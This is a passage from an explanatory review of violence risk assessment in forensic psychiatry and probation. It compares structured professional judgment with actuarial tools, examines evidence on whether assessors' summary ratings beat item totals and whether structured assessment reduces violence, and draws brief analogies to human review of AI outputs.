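In this example, about 40% of the flagged people become violent and about 90% of the low-risk people don't, close to the review's medians of 41% for positive predictive value and 91% for negative predictive value. At that negative predictive value, a service could release about ten low-risk people for each one who goes on to be violent.

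The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because 68% of the people in the example would not have been violent anyway and because the instruments reach it by flagging almost three quarters of the group. If the base rate were 10%, only about 14% of the people flagged would become violent. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the instruments may be useful for screening out people at low risk, but that a court or hospital should not detain or release anyone on the result alone.

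Many of these instruments matter most for patients leaving secure hospitals. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of such patients, covering 10,460 people and 36 instruments. Their pooled estimates include only independent tests with at least 100 patients.

| Instrument | Independent tests | Pooled AUC for violent reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
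|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20 Version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Historical items of the HCR-20 alone | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.73 |

The HCR-20 and the VRAG predicted violence about equally well. The ten historical items alone did at least as well as the full HCR-20, although that estimate comes from only three tests and has a wide margin of error. If that result holds up, an assessor who only wants to rank patients by long-term risk could stop after reading the file. The clinical and risk management items would then be worth the extra work only if they helped staff decide what to treat. The current version of the HCR-20, Version 3, had too few suitable studies for a pooled estimate.

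The VRAG-R, the successor to the VRAG, is simpler to score. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 15 studies with 3,932 people, its AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending, 0.71 for any reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. The figure for violent reoffending is slightly above the HCR-20's 0.69, but the two come from different people, countries and follow-up periods, and their confidence intervals overlap.

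### What "no clear difference" means

A review may find no difference because none exists or because it has too little data to detect one. Given the margins of error around the HCR-20 and VRAG estimates, either instrument could be better by about 0.07, which is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst estimates in the table above. To rule out a difference this large, reviewers would need many more studies that test both kinds of instrument on the same people.

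The results also mostly concern how well the instruments rank people by risk. Only one of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed checked whether predicted rates of violence matched the actual ones, and only nine reported figures such as the share of violent people the instrument had flagged. They judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because of poor statistical analysis.

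Even so, SPJ instruments don't clearly trail actuarial tools in these reviews, which suggests that letting assessors weigh the items does not seriously harm prediction. That is evidence against the strongest claim for actuarial tools, that professional judgment is too poor to have any part in the estimate. The results are equally evidence against any claim that an assessor's knowledge of the individual makes SPJ much better at prediction. A service that chooses SPJ should therefore have another reason, such as needing a treatment plan as well as a risk estimate.

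The main exception in this evidence is sexual offending, for which Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that actuarial tools reached 0.68 and SPJ instruments 0.63. They concluded that actuarial tools improved more on unaided judgment than SPJ instruments did, but noted that few studies had compared the two approaches directly.

### When designers test their own instruments

Many studies of an instrument's accuracy come from people who helped create it. According to Palo Alto University, a 2013 meta-analysis, also by Singh, Grann and Fazel, found an average diagnostic odds ratio of 6.2 in studies by an instrument's designers and 3.1 in independent studies. This measure of accuracy is the odds of a flag for someone who became violent divided by the odds of a flag for someone who did not. In 25 of the studies, an author had designed or translated the instrument, and none of the 25 disclosed this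 as a conflict of interest.

Part of the gap may have innocent causes. Designers know their instrument well, so they may train raters better and follow the manual more closely. They may also test it on people similar to those they made it for. Less innocently, they may leave disappointing results unpublished. The gap was no longer clear when the researchers counted people at moderate risk as unflagged.

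This authorship effect doesn't obviously favour either type of instrument. Designers reported better results than independent researchers did for both SPJ and actuarial instruments, although neither gap was statistically significant alone. Among the independent studies, SPJ instruments had the higher odds ratio, at 5.1 compared with 2.6. However, the actuarial group included the Psychopathy Checklist, a personality measure, and the LSI-R, which predicts crime in general, so a comparison limited to violence instruments might have given a different result.

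Burghart, in *Risk assessment at the policing stage*, summarises a newer meta-analysis of tools that police officers use, covering 29 studies and 256,125 people. The pooled AUC was 0.67, and developers again reported notably better results than independent researchers.

None of this research covers AI products, but the incentives are similar. A company that sells an AI score benefits when the score looks accurate, and its staff know which cases the score handles best. An organisation that plans to rely on such a score has good reason to have outsiders test it on the organisation's own cases first.

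### A disappointing test of the HCR-20 Version 3

Because Version 3 lacks pooled results, individual studies of it matter more, and one large study had poor results. Coid and colleagues followed 409 patients discharged into the community from 32 medium secure units in England and Wales. Researchers used records and staff interviews to rate the patients' risk factors around the time of discharge and again six months later. After each rating, they checked who was violent over the next six months. About 14% of patients were violent in the first period and 12.5% in the second.

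The historical items together had an AUC of 0.60, and the clinical items and the risk management items each had an AUC of 0.67. Symptoms of major mental disorder, at 0.52, predicted later violence barely better than chance. The team wrote that they were "unable to validate" the instrument in these patients.

That verdict is harsher than some of the results justify. An AUC of 0.67 is close to the 0.69 that Ogonah and colleagues found for Version 2. Some items also could do little to distinguish between these patients. Past violence had an AUC of 0.49, but hospitals had detained the patients after violent or criminal behaviour, so most of them probably got the top rating. The study also tested only the items and their totals, not the summary ratings, so it shows that the items predicted weakly but not how well an assessor could have used them.

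Coid and colleagues attribute the weaker results for clinical items to timing, since symptoms a patient has in March may have gone by August, when the violence happens. When they compared risk factors with violence in the same six months, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for the clinical items and from 0.52 to 0.68 for symptoms.

However, a hospital can't use the higher figures to predict which patients will become violent, because the ratings and the violence cover the same period. The violence may also have affected some of the ratings. A patient who has just hit someone may become more distressed, and staff who know about the attack may describe him as less stable. The authors acknowledge that they could not establish which came first, but they think it more plausible that the risk factors led to the violence. Their results still support rating changeable factors often, since a rating made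 at discharge may be out of date within months.

### The same label, different rates

There is no general figure for how many patients rated as high risk become violent. In 57 samples of people assessed with eight common instruments, the median rate of violence in the high-risk groups was 12.9% a year, but half of the samples had rates below 6.5% or above 19%. Among people rated high risk on the HCR-20, the annual rate ranged from 5% to 100%.

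The extremes are partly due to how researchers calculated annual rates. They divided the share of people who were violent by the length of the follow-up in years, and capped the result at 100%. If a quarter of a group is violent during three months on a ward, the annual rate is 100%, even though most of the group harmed nobody. But much of the variation was real. High-risk groups were more violent in places where the other patients were also more violent, as expected given the higher base rates.

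The odds of violence were 25% lower for people in the high-risk groups of actuarial tools than for people whom SPJ assessors rated high. This does not necessarily mean that SPJ assessors were better at finding dangerous people, because the researchers had to choose which actuarial scores to call high, and a stricter cut-off would have left a smaller and more violent group.

A high rating therefore means that the patient is probably more dangerous than the hospital's other patients, but it does not show how dangerous. To estimate the probability of violence for patients rated high, the hospital would need to record its own ratings and track which patients were later violent.

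### From the group to the individual

Hart, Michie and Cooke's objection to individual estimates would apply even if the hospital had a reliable local rate. Suppose that 40 of 100 people with a certain score became violent. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the margin of error, gives a range of 31% to 50% for the true rate among people with that score. To calculate margins for individuals, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the group's rate but entered a group size of one. In this example, that would give a range of 4% to 92%.

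A parole board needs to know how much weight to give the 40% estimate, and the range from 31% to 50% is a better guide to that than the second range. The second range is for the observed rate in a "group" of one, which can only be 0% or 100% because a single person will either be violent or not. Any valid range for that rate would have to be very wide, even if the board knew for certain that the man's risk was 40%. This is why Hanson and Howard's reply about two-valued outcomes is convincing.

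The reply doesn't show that 40% is the right figure for this man, though, because he also belongs to other groups, such as men of his age or men who have finished treatment, whose rates may differ. Fazel and colleagues take the cautious position that instruments can sort people roughly into groups but cannot safely determine what a particular person will do.

SPJ also faces this problem, even though the assessor studies one person's history instead of looking up a rate. An assessor who learns that Daniel attacks people when he stops his medication still has to judge how often men like him stop, and how often an attack follows. If studying the individual closely solved the problem, SPJ instruments should rank people clearly better than actuarial tools do, and so far they have not.

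## Whether the assessor's final rating beats adding up the items

Comparisons between SPJ instruments and actuarial tools can't isolate the effect of the assessor's judgment, because the two kinds of instrument also use different items. A cleaner test keeps the items the same. Researchers add up an assessor's item ratings, then check whether the total or the assessor's summary rating better predicts who becomes violent. If people like Daniel are violent more often than people like Owen, who has the same total but a lower summary rating, the assessor's judgment has added information that the total lacks.

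On average, the assessor's final rating predicts violence about as well as the total of the item scores. The rating also seems to contain some information that the total lacks, but it is unclear how much that information would improve decisions.

### An early test on 100 patients

In *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, Douglas, Ogloff and Hart studied 100 patients released from hospital after a verdict of not guilty by reason of mental disorder. Two trained raters scored the HCR-20 from the patients' files as they stood at discharge, then rated each patient low, moderate or high. Other researchers, who did not know these ratings, searched clinical and criminal records covering an average of about three and a half years. They found that 22 patients had attacked, tried to attack or threatened someone.

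Both raters assessed 50 of the patients. They gave the same summary rating to 35 of them and never disagreed by two levels. Their weighted kappa was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on the five risk management items, where the equivalent figures ranged from 0.01 to 0.54. Disagreements on single items may partly cancel out in an overall rating, or both raters may have relied on a similar general impression of the patient.

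The summary ratings had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the type of violence. The team used the historical, clinical and risk management scores to model how soon patients became violent, and adding the summary rating improved the model significantly. The rating still helped when the model included gender, a psychopathy score and the number of items that the rater thought could justify a high rating on their own.

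This setting favoured judgment. The item scores predicted violence less well than in some earlier HCR-20 studies, so the assessor had more room to improve on them. Only two people made the ratings, and two of the three authors had helped to develop the HCR-20.

### Two meta-analyses

*Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk* (Guy, 2008) pooled results from 113 reports on SPJ instruments. For antisocial behaviour of any kind, the average AUC was 0.69 for summary ratings and 0.68 for total scores. Summary ratings did better for five of the seven outcome types. The gaps were widest for violence against partners (0.73 for ratings, 0.63 for totals) and for physical violence including sexual violence (0.77 for ratings, 0.68 for totals).

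These gaps may reflect differences between the samples more than the assessors' judgment. For partner violence, the average for ratings came from 4 samples and the average for totals from 8. For physical violence, the numbers were 9 and 40. The two averages therefore cover partly different people, and the samples with ratings may have had better files or patients who were easier to tell apart.

*The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* (Chevalier, 2017) avoided this problem by including only studies that tested summary ratings and total scores on the same people. Across 69 samples with 10,871 people, the average AUC was 0.701 for summary ratings and 0.698 for totals. The difference was statistically significant in only eight samples, compared with about four expected by chance. Five of the eight favoured the rating and three the total.

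In some studies, the summary rating and the total differed widely. The rating was 0.89 and the total 0.70 in a study of 108 adolescents, but in a study of 613 people assessed with the HCR-20, the total was higher, at 0.68 against 0.58. Chevalier also averaged the absolute gaps between the two, got about 0.05, and took this as evidence of a real difference. But the average absolute gap would be above zero even if chance produced all the gaps.

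In both meta-analyses, final ratings and item totals perform almost equally well on average. The two differ on whether ratings do better for particular kinds of violence. Chevalier found that the type of outcome did not explain whether ratings or totals did better, and I give that finding more weight because it compares the two methods on the same people.

Research on sexual offending shows how indirect comparisons can mislead. In Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's meta-analysis, SPJ summary ratings predicted sexual offences less well than actuarial tools did. The total score on the Sexual Violence Risk-20 (SVR-20), an SPJ instrument for sexual offending, did about as well as the actuarial tools, which seems to suggest that assessors lost accuracy when they made a final rating. Yet in the three samples where Chevalier could compare the SVR-20's total and rating directly, the rating had the higher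 AUC each time, by 0.03 to 0.07. None of these differences was significant, but they don't support the idea that judgment reduced accuracy.

### What the rating adds to the total

Two predictors can be equally accurate but wrong about different people, so Chevalier collected results from 23 samples in which one statistical model included both the total and the summary rating. With the total held constant, each step up in the rating, such as from low to moderate, roughly doubled the odds of the outcome (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.51). Each extra point on the total raised the odds by 9% when the rating was held constant. By my calculation, one step in the rating raised the odds about as much as eight points on the total, although this is rough because the instruments have different scales.

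The study by Douglas, Ogloff and Hart shows the same pattern. Chevalier lists its AUCs as 0.69 for the rating and 0.67 for the total, a difference chance could easily explain, yet the rating clearly improved the model. The total and the rating usually correlate strongly, at 0.72 on average, but each can still contribute something.

The extra information may not come from skilful weighing of the items. Assessors using the SAVRY, for example, consider protective factors in the summary rating, but Chevalier's total included only the risk items. A total that also counted protective factors might have narrowed the gap. The 23 samples could also have been unusual, since researchers may publish this kind of analysis only when it favours the rating. Chevalier obtained unpublished results for 17 of them and found no sign that the published results were more favourable, though most of the researchers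 contacted did not send data.

Both methods did worse in practice than in research. The average AUC was 0.66 for summary ratings and 0.65 for totals when assessors made the ratings for real decisions, compared with 0.71 for both when the ratings were only for a study. Working conditions therefore don't seem to worsen the final judgment more than they worsen the item ratings.

### Why few studies test the final rating

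Most research on the HCR-20 leaves out the assessor's final judgment. Of the 191 studies of Version 2 that Challinor and colleagues reviewed, 176 (92%) used scores, while only 40 (21%) looked at the final rating. All 95 studies that tested how well the instrument predicted violence used a score, and only 24 also tested a rating that the assessor had reached without adding up the items. Four studies used cut-offs to convert the total into a rating of low, moderate or high, contrary to the manual.

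Challinor and colleagues conclude that this evidence mainly supports the HCR-20 as an actuarial tool. That is a fair description of the studies that used only scores. A hospital that cites those studies to justify its assessors' final ratings is relying on tests of adding up the item scores, which is not how its assessors reach their ratings.

An organisation that reviews AI outputs could avoid this gap by storing each reviewer's checklist answers as well as the final verdict. It could then test whether using the verdicts identified more real faults than adding up the answers. This is an inference from the violence research, which did not study AI review.

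### What three categories leave out

Comparing AUCs is slightly unfair to assessors. An HCR-20 total can take any value from 0 to 40, but the summary rating has only three levels, so many people tie. The table shows six invented people whose ratings depend only on their totals, with 0 to 13 rated low, 14 to 26 moderate and 27 to 40 high.

| Person | Total | Category | Later violent? |
|---|---|---|---|
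| A | 34 | High | Yes |
| B | 28 | High | No |
| C | 25 | Moderate | Yes |
| D | 22 | Moderate | Yes |
| E | 16 | Moderate | No |
| F | 9 | Low | No |

There are nine ways to pair a violent person with a non-violent one. The total puts the violent person higher in seven of them, so its AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. The categories get four pairs right and produce three ties, all in pairs that the total ranked correctly: A with B, C with E, and D with E. Each tie counts as half, so their AUC is 5.5/9, or 0.61.

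The loss is usually smaller than this. Suppose the totals of violent and non-violent people follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the total has an AUC of 0.70. If an assessor sorted people by their totals into three groups of about equal size, the AUC would fall to about 0.67. The actual summary ratings had an average AUC of 0.70, so the assessors seem to have made up for the lost detail with information that was not in the total. This fits the evidence that the rating adds information, but the calculation depends on the assumed curves.

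SPJ does not require the final judgment to have three levels. Guy notes that assessors could express it in other ways, but that all the known research had used three categories. A rating with seven or ten levels might lose less information if assessors could use the extra levels consistently.

### Why a simple sum is hard to beat

Sums that weight all 20 items equally do well despite looking crude, and Dawes (1979) explained why in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A "proper" linear model multiplies each item by the weight that best fits past data, then adds up the results. An "improper" one uses weights chosen in some other way, such as equal weights.

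In one example, Dawes used admission test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college to predict how highly a university's psychology staff would rate 111 graduate students. With equal weights, the predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the staff's ratings. With weights fitted to some students and tested on others, the correlation was 0.38. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, though only 23 students had comparable committee ratings.

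Fitted weights can predict worse than equal ones because small samples produce unstable weights. Dawes suggests that a formula may need 15 or 20 cases per item before fitted weights do better. The HCR-20 has 20 items, so it would need 300 to 400 people, which is more than most samples in Chevalier's meta-analysis had.

Even perfect weights may improve little on adding up the items. If two uncorrelated items have the same spread and the first matters twice as much as the second, the correctly weighted score has a correlation of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with the simple sum. If the items have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, this rises to 0.98. An assessor who correctly gives one item twice the weight of another will therefore rank most people almost exactly as the sum does.

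Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing and rating the relevant facts but poor at combining them. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then judged how severe each case was overall. The overall judgments did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' own ratings of the features did.

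SPJ assessors, by contrast, do about as well as the sum of their own item ratings. This may be because they have just worked through a list on which nearly every item counts toward higher risk, so a person with many risk factors is likely to seem dangerous. The high correlation between item totals and final ratings fits this explanation, but no study here tested it.

### Would finer item ratings help?

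The total also loses detail, because each item has only three levels. A man with one serious assault and a man with twenty can both get the top rating for past violence. An assessor who remembers the difference can use it in the summary rating, which may be one way the rating adds information.

Finer item ratings might improve the total. Minoudis and colleagues tried a seven-point scale with 225 men, giving totals from 0 to 120. Ratings on different items were somewhat more consistent with each other than on the usual scale, with an internal consistency of 0.83 for the full list, up from 0.76. Four of the ten historical items were individually linked to violence on the new scale, compared with one on the usual scale, but the team judged the two scales about equally good overall.

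The violence in this study took place in the six months before the ratings. Clinicians may have known about it when they rated the men, so the study can't show how well either scale predicts future violence. The team also did not test summary ratings, so we still don't know whether remembering severity helps assessors.

### When judgment could help, and when it could hurt

Assessors add the most when one fact should outweigh everything else. Guy points out that a sum loses this information. A man with few risk factors who has bought a gun and named his intended victim would have a low total, but no sensible assessor would rate him low risk.

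Such cases are too rare to change the AUC much. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people will be violent, and that five of the 100 have a decisive fact in their files. Their item totals place them in the middle of the non-violent group, but an assessor moves them to the top. The AUC rises by only 0.025, even though the assessor has identified five more people who will be violent. The benefit disappears if assessors see decisive facts where there are none, which is the danger Skeem and Monahan warned about.

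Judgment might also help when one factor strengthens another's effect. Suppose violence occurs in 5% of patients with neither delusions about neighbours nor a shared wall, 10% of those with only one, and 40% of those with both. Adding the separate effects would put the risk for patients with both at 15%, which is far too low. Daniel's assessor, who knows how his delusions lead to attacks, could do better. But the sum would still rank a patient with both factors above a patient with one, all else being equal. Dawes relied on the fact that a sum can rank people well without describing exactly how the factors work together, as long as more of each factor means more risk.

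The main argument against judgment is that people are inconsistent. An assessor may rate the same file differently after a bad week or after reading about a murder, while a sum changes only if the item ratings do. Dawes describes a study in which researchers built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinical psychologists who made diagnoses from a personality test. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. The formulas used no information that the psychologists lacked, but they applied each psychologist's usual way of weighing the evidence every time.

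These gains and losses could both be real and cancel out. In Chevalier's samples, the average difference between the two AUCs was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.02. If assessors do gain accuracy by catching decisive facts, they seem to lose about as much by being inconsistent and using only three categories.

A second assessor could reduce the inconsistency without replacing judgment with a formula. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart estimated that averaging two assessors' summary ratings would raise their reliability from 0.61 to 0.76. Using two assessors would double the work, and it would not correct a mistake they both make.

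## Whether structured assessment reduces violence

SPJ assessors predict violence about as well as formulas do, so the extra work of writing formulations and management plans needs another justification. Supporters of SPJ say its purpose is prevention. Stephen Hart, who helped develop the HCR-20, wrote in 1998 that "the clinical task is violence prevention, not violence prediction". By that standard, an assessment succeeds if fewer people get hurt afterwards.

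The evidence that structured assessment reduces violence is mixed. In two randomised trials, aggression fell on psychiatric wards where nurses filled in short checklists every day, but other ward studies found no clear benefit. A randomised trial of START, a structured professional judgment instrument, found no reduction in violence or crime among forensic outpatients.

### From a rated item to a changed outcome

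Rating a risk doesn't prevent violence by itself. Daniel's rating on insight protects his neighbours only if the plan deals with his wish to stop his medication, a nurse gives him the injection, he accepts it, and the drug keeps his delusions away. If any of these steps fails, the neighbours may be no safer than they would have been without the assessment.

*Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence* (Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson, 2018) reviewed 73 studies of 34 tools, both SPJ and actuarial, for evidence on these steps. The studies included 31,551 patients and offenders and 10,002 professionals.

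Sometimes professionals complete the assessment and then ignore it. In one study, researchers observed 69 meetings between probation officers and their clients, and saw an officer use the tool for case management only once. Self-reported use is higher. In another study, 80% of youth probation officers said they used the tool when making decisions about services.

Higher risk ratings seem to be linked to more intervention. Police officers recommended a median of four protective measures for partner-violence offenders rated high on the SARA, and two for those rated low. Most of the 36 studies on this question found at least a moderate link between risk level and the intensity of the response. However, professionals may also intervene more with dangerous people when they have no tool, and only two of the studies compared responses with and without one.

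Matching help to people's needs is harder. In 7 of 17 studies, plans or services generally addressed fewer than half of the needs that the assessment had identified. In another nine, they usually addressed 50% to 69%. One study compared the needs in clinicians' reports on young people with the services those young people received. The clinicians commonly mentioned problems with family, school or work, but the probation officers who read the reports provided services for only 31% of the needs.

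Viljoen and colleagues suggest several reasons why needs go unmet. The right service may not exist, staff may concentrate on a few urgent problems, or the person may not turn up. Assessments also seem to have less influence when someone other than the assessor makes the decision. In one study, VRAG scores predicted what psychiatrists recommended but not what the tribunal decided. The 17 studies show that many needs go unmet after an assessment, but none had a comparison group without a tool, so they can't show whether the assessment made a difference.

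Clear rules about what should follow a rating may help. Officers at one group of youth probation offices completed the standard SAVRY training, but their decisions still had no significant link to young people's risk levels. The link appeared only after the offices introduced policies and protocols for using the tool.

### Two trials of daily checks on wards

The first randomised trial took place in German-speaking Switzerland between 2002 and 2004. The researchers assigned whole wards, not individual patients, because nurses who had learned the method could not easily set it aside when treating patients in the control group. Four acute psychiatric wards introduced the assessment and five carried on as usual. Each ward recorded incidents for three months before the change and three months after it.

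On the assessment wards, nurses rated every new patient twice a day for the first three days with the Brøset Violence Checklist. They noted six behaviours, such as confusion, irritability and verbal threats, and added their overall impression of the risk on a sliding scale. Together these gave a score from 0 to 12. According to the form, about one in four patients with a score of 10 or more would attack someone during the next shift. For scores of 7 to 9, the researchers suggested that staff discuss measures from a printed list, which ranged from a walk outdoors to physical restraint. For higher scores, they recommended a meeting of the whole team.

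| Events per 100 patient-days | Assessment wards, before | Assessment wards, after | Control wards, before | Control wards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aggressive incidents | 1.33 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Physical attacks | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Coercive measures, such as restraint | 2.40 | 1.75 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

Severe incidents fell by 41% on the assessment wards and 15% on the control wards. But the assessment wards had more aggression to begin with, and all four of their managers had described it as a big problem. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal after a few bad months. The most severe incidents did not become less common.

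The main result is also less certain than the researchers' significance test (P < 0.001) suggests. Allowing for the fall on the control wards, the rate of severe incidents fell by about 31%. A simple calculation from the published counts, which treats incidents as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval from a 56% fall to a 6% rise. Incidents on the same ward are probably not independent, so the true margin of error is likely to be wider. By the same calculation, the drop in coercive measures is somewhat more certain.

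Five other wards chose to introduce the checklist without randomisation, and severe incidents there fell by 52%. Staff who want a new method may use it better, but they may also differ in other ways. These wards also had fewer patients with schizophrenia.

A second trial included 597 patients on four wards of one Rotterdam hospital. After ten weeks of baseline records, the researchers randomly chose two wards to assess patients for the next 30 weeks. Each day, nurses on these wards spent about five minutes per patient completing the Brøset checklist and a short scale of daily functioning. Once a week they spent another 15 minutes on longer scales. The team discussed the results every day and used them to plan care.

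Aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on the assessment wards and rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on the control wards. After the change, patients on the assessment wards also spent much less time in seclusion (locked alone in a room) than patients on the control wards, although staff on both sets of wards secluded patients about equally often. The drop in incidents is large, but the nurses who did the assessments also recorded the aggression, and they knew which wards were trying the new method. If they had come to see minor outbursts as less serious, they might have recorded fewer of them.

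Other ward studies have been less encouraging. Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues (2016), in *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards*, tested the Brøset checklist on 15 wards with a partly random design and found no clear reduction in violence. Florisse and Delespaul (2020), in *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward*, compared the 26 weeks before and after a ward introduced a risk assessment. Aggression did not fall, time in seclusion rose by more than ten hours on average, and nurses felt more stressed. The study had no control ward, so another change that year could have caused these results, but it does show that daily ratings don't reliably bring the benefits seen in Rotterdam.

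None of this directly tests SPJ. The Brøset checklist sums its ratings into a score, which the Swiss version tied to suggested actions. Nurses did not have to write a formulation or scenarios.

### Trials of START

Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues (2013) ran the closest test of whether SPJ prevents violence, reported in *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry*. They randomised 58 case managers at three Dutch clinics and included 632 of their clients. Case managers in the intervention group rated each client with START, while the client filled in a version written for clients. The two then compared their answers and tried to agree on a treatment plan. Clients in the control group received usual care, without routine structured assessment.

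Follow-up lasted 16 months on average, and the researchers counted how many clients had at least one violent or criminal incident in the last six months of it. In the intervention group, the share fell from 21.3% at baseline to 18.1%. In the control group, it fell further, from 21.7% to 12.7%. The odds of an incident were 1.46 times as high in the intervention group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 2.44. The trial therefore shows no sign of a benefit, though a small one remains possible.

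Of the 310 clients in the intervention group, 35% never had the new assessment and planning session, and only 23% had more than one. This poor delivery could explain the lack of benefit, but the researchers still found none when they looked only at clients who had received the intervention. That comparison is weaker than the main one because the clients who got the sessions may have differed from those who did not.

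Timing may have mattered too. Clients had already been in care for about 26 months on average when they joined the study, so much of the possible improvement may have come earlier. Troquete and colleagues also suggest that case managers may have identified problems they couldn't solve, such as poverty or a destructive relationship. Or the shared planning may have shifted attention from the causes of offending to the client's general quality of life. If so, START might work better without the shared planning, but the trial tested the two together, so it can't show the effect of either one alone.

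*Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* (2022) reports a much more positive result from a later five-year trial in eight forensic hospital units for men, which began using START at different times. Staff used mechanical restraint, such as straps, 82% less often during the START periods. The analysis covered only 50 of the 156 patients, those with an initial aggression score above zero. Restraint could also fall because staff became more reluctant to use it, even if patients were no less violent. But patients' scores on the Brøset checklist improved as well, which suggests that at least some of the change was in their behaviour.

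### What reviews say about prevention

Viljoen and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether risk tools reduce violence or reoffending. Besides the two ward trials and the Dutch START trial, they found nine non-randomised studies. Violence or offending fell in two of these and did not change overall in six, and the remaining study had mixed results. In a separate meta-analysis, adopting risk tools was associated with slightly less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85), but the result was no longer significant once the reviewers removed studies at high risk of bias.

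Recent work has not settled whether structured assessment reduces violence. Sweden's agency for health technology assessment, SBU, published a report on violence risk assessment in psychiatry in 2025. The five systematic reviews listed in its appendix, *Bilaga 2 Inkluderade systematiska översikter* (2025), all measured how well tools predict violence, not whether using them prevents it. Recent ward projects are small. Mathew, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Using Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression to Reduce Agitation*, studied a daily checklist on two American units for two and a half months. Mansoor, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Doctor-Led DASA-IV to Inform MDT Risk Assessment*, audited the same checklist on a London ward and still described the evidence on its impact as limited.

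### Why frequent checks might work better

No trial has compared frequent short checks with occasional long assessments in similar patients, so any explanation for the different results is interpretation. The most plausible explanation is that daily checks let staff act sooner after noticing a problem. A Swiss nurse who saw a patient becoming irritable could reduce the demands on him or take him for a walk within the hour. A Dutch case manager who identified a client's debts might have had no way to clear them, and might not see the client again for weeks.

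The ward checks also happened much more often. Swiss nurses were supposed to rate each new patient six times in three days. In the START trial, the 201 clients who received the intervention had a total of 297 sessions, about one and a half each, in well over a year. Many of the relevant facts, such as whether someone is agitated or drunk, could have changed several times between sessions.

Short-term predictions may also be more accurate. *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital* (2023) cites a systematic review in which tools that assess risk over the next 24 hours predicted violence on wards better than broader tools such as the HCR-20. In the Rotterdam study, seclusions were shorter on the assessment wards than on the control wards, but no less frequent. The researchers thought this might be because frequent ratings let staff see sooner that a patient was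 calm enough to come out.

But the ward trials differed from the START trial in almost everything else, including the patients, the level of staff control and the type of incident counted. The checklist may also have worked simply by making nurses more alert, in which case the exact items would matter little. Florisse and Delespaul's results show that frequent assessment can take up nurses' time without reducing aggression.

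### When prevention makes a good rating look wrong

If assessment leads to effective prevention, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose a probation service rates 100 people high, and 40 of them would offend if left alone. The service supervises all 100 closely, which reduces the number who offend to 20. It also rates another 100 people low and gives them no extra supervision, and 10 of them offend.

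| | If nobody got extra supervision | With supervision for those rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high: offend, out of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Rated low: offend, out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value of a high rating | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the rating | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The ratings are the same in both columns, but in the second they look much less accurate because the service acted on them. If supervision had prevented 30 of the 40 offences, both groups would have offended at the same rate, and the ratings would have appeared to have no predictive value.

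This may be one reason ratings made for real decisions had a lower average AUC in Chevalier's meta-analysis than ratings made only for research. But it doesn't explain every rating that turns out wrong. Another service might also see 20 of its 100 high-rated people offend because only 20 were ever going to, and its supervision had no effect. The two services' records would look identical. Since many needs go unaddressed after an assessment, a service can't assume that it prevented violence by the high-rated people who didn't offend.

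A service could tell the two explanations apart by randomly giving the extra supervision to half of the people rated high. In the first service, about 20 of the 50 people without it would offend, compared with 10 of the 50 with it. In the second, about 10 would offend in each half. Few services would leave people they consider dangerous without extra supervision, so a more realistic trial would compare two levels of it. That would show the effect of moving from the lower level to the higher one, but not how many people would have offended with no extra supervision.

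The ward and START trials avoid this problem because they compared the amount of violence between groups instead of checking whether each rating came true. They can therefore show whether the combination of assessment and response worked, but not how accurate the ratings were.

Reviewers of AI outputs are likely to face a similar problem, although this is an inference from violence risk. If a reviewer flags AI-written code as dangerous and a programmer rewrites it, the new code may run without trouble and the flag may look unnecessary. But the team can run the original code in an isolated test system to see whether the fault was real, whereas Daniel's hospital cannot find out what he would have done without his injection.

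## What happens when professionals override a computed score

In many probation and prison services, a formula sets the risk level, and a professional who disagrees can change that level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) contrasts this with SPJ, in which no formula sets an initial level.

In most studies, overrides made the risk levels less accurate or did not improve them. Most of this research is about arrests or convictions for any crime, not violence alone, and none of it is about the review of AI outputs.

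### The broken-leg case

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the case for formulas, also gave the best-known argument for overriding them. In his example, a formula uses a man's habits to predict that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction.

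Orton and colleagues give a similar example from risk assessment: a physically incapacitated woman with a high score. In Minnesota, the committees that set risk levels for people leaving prison after sexual offences can consider a debilitating illness or a stated intention to reoffend, according to Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*.

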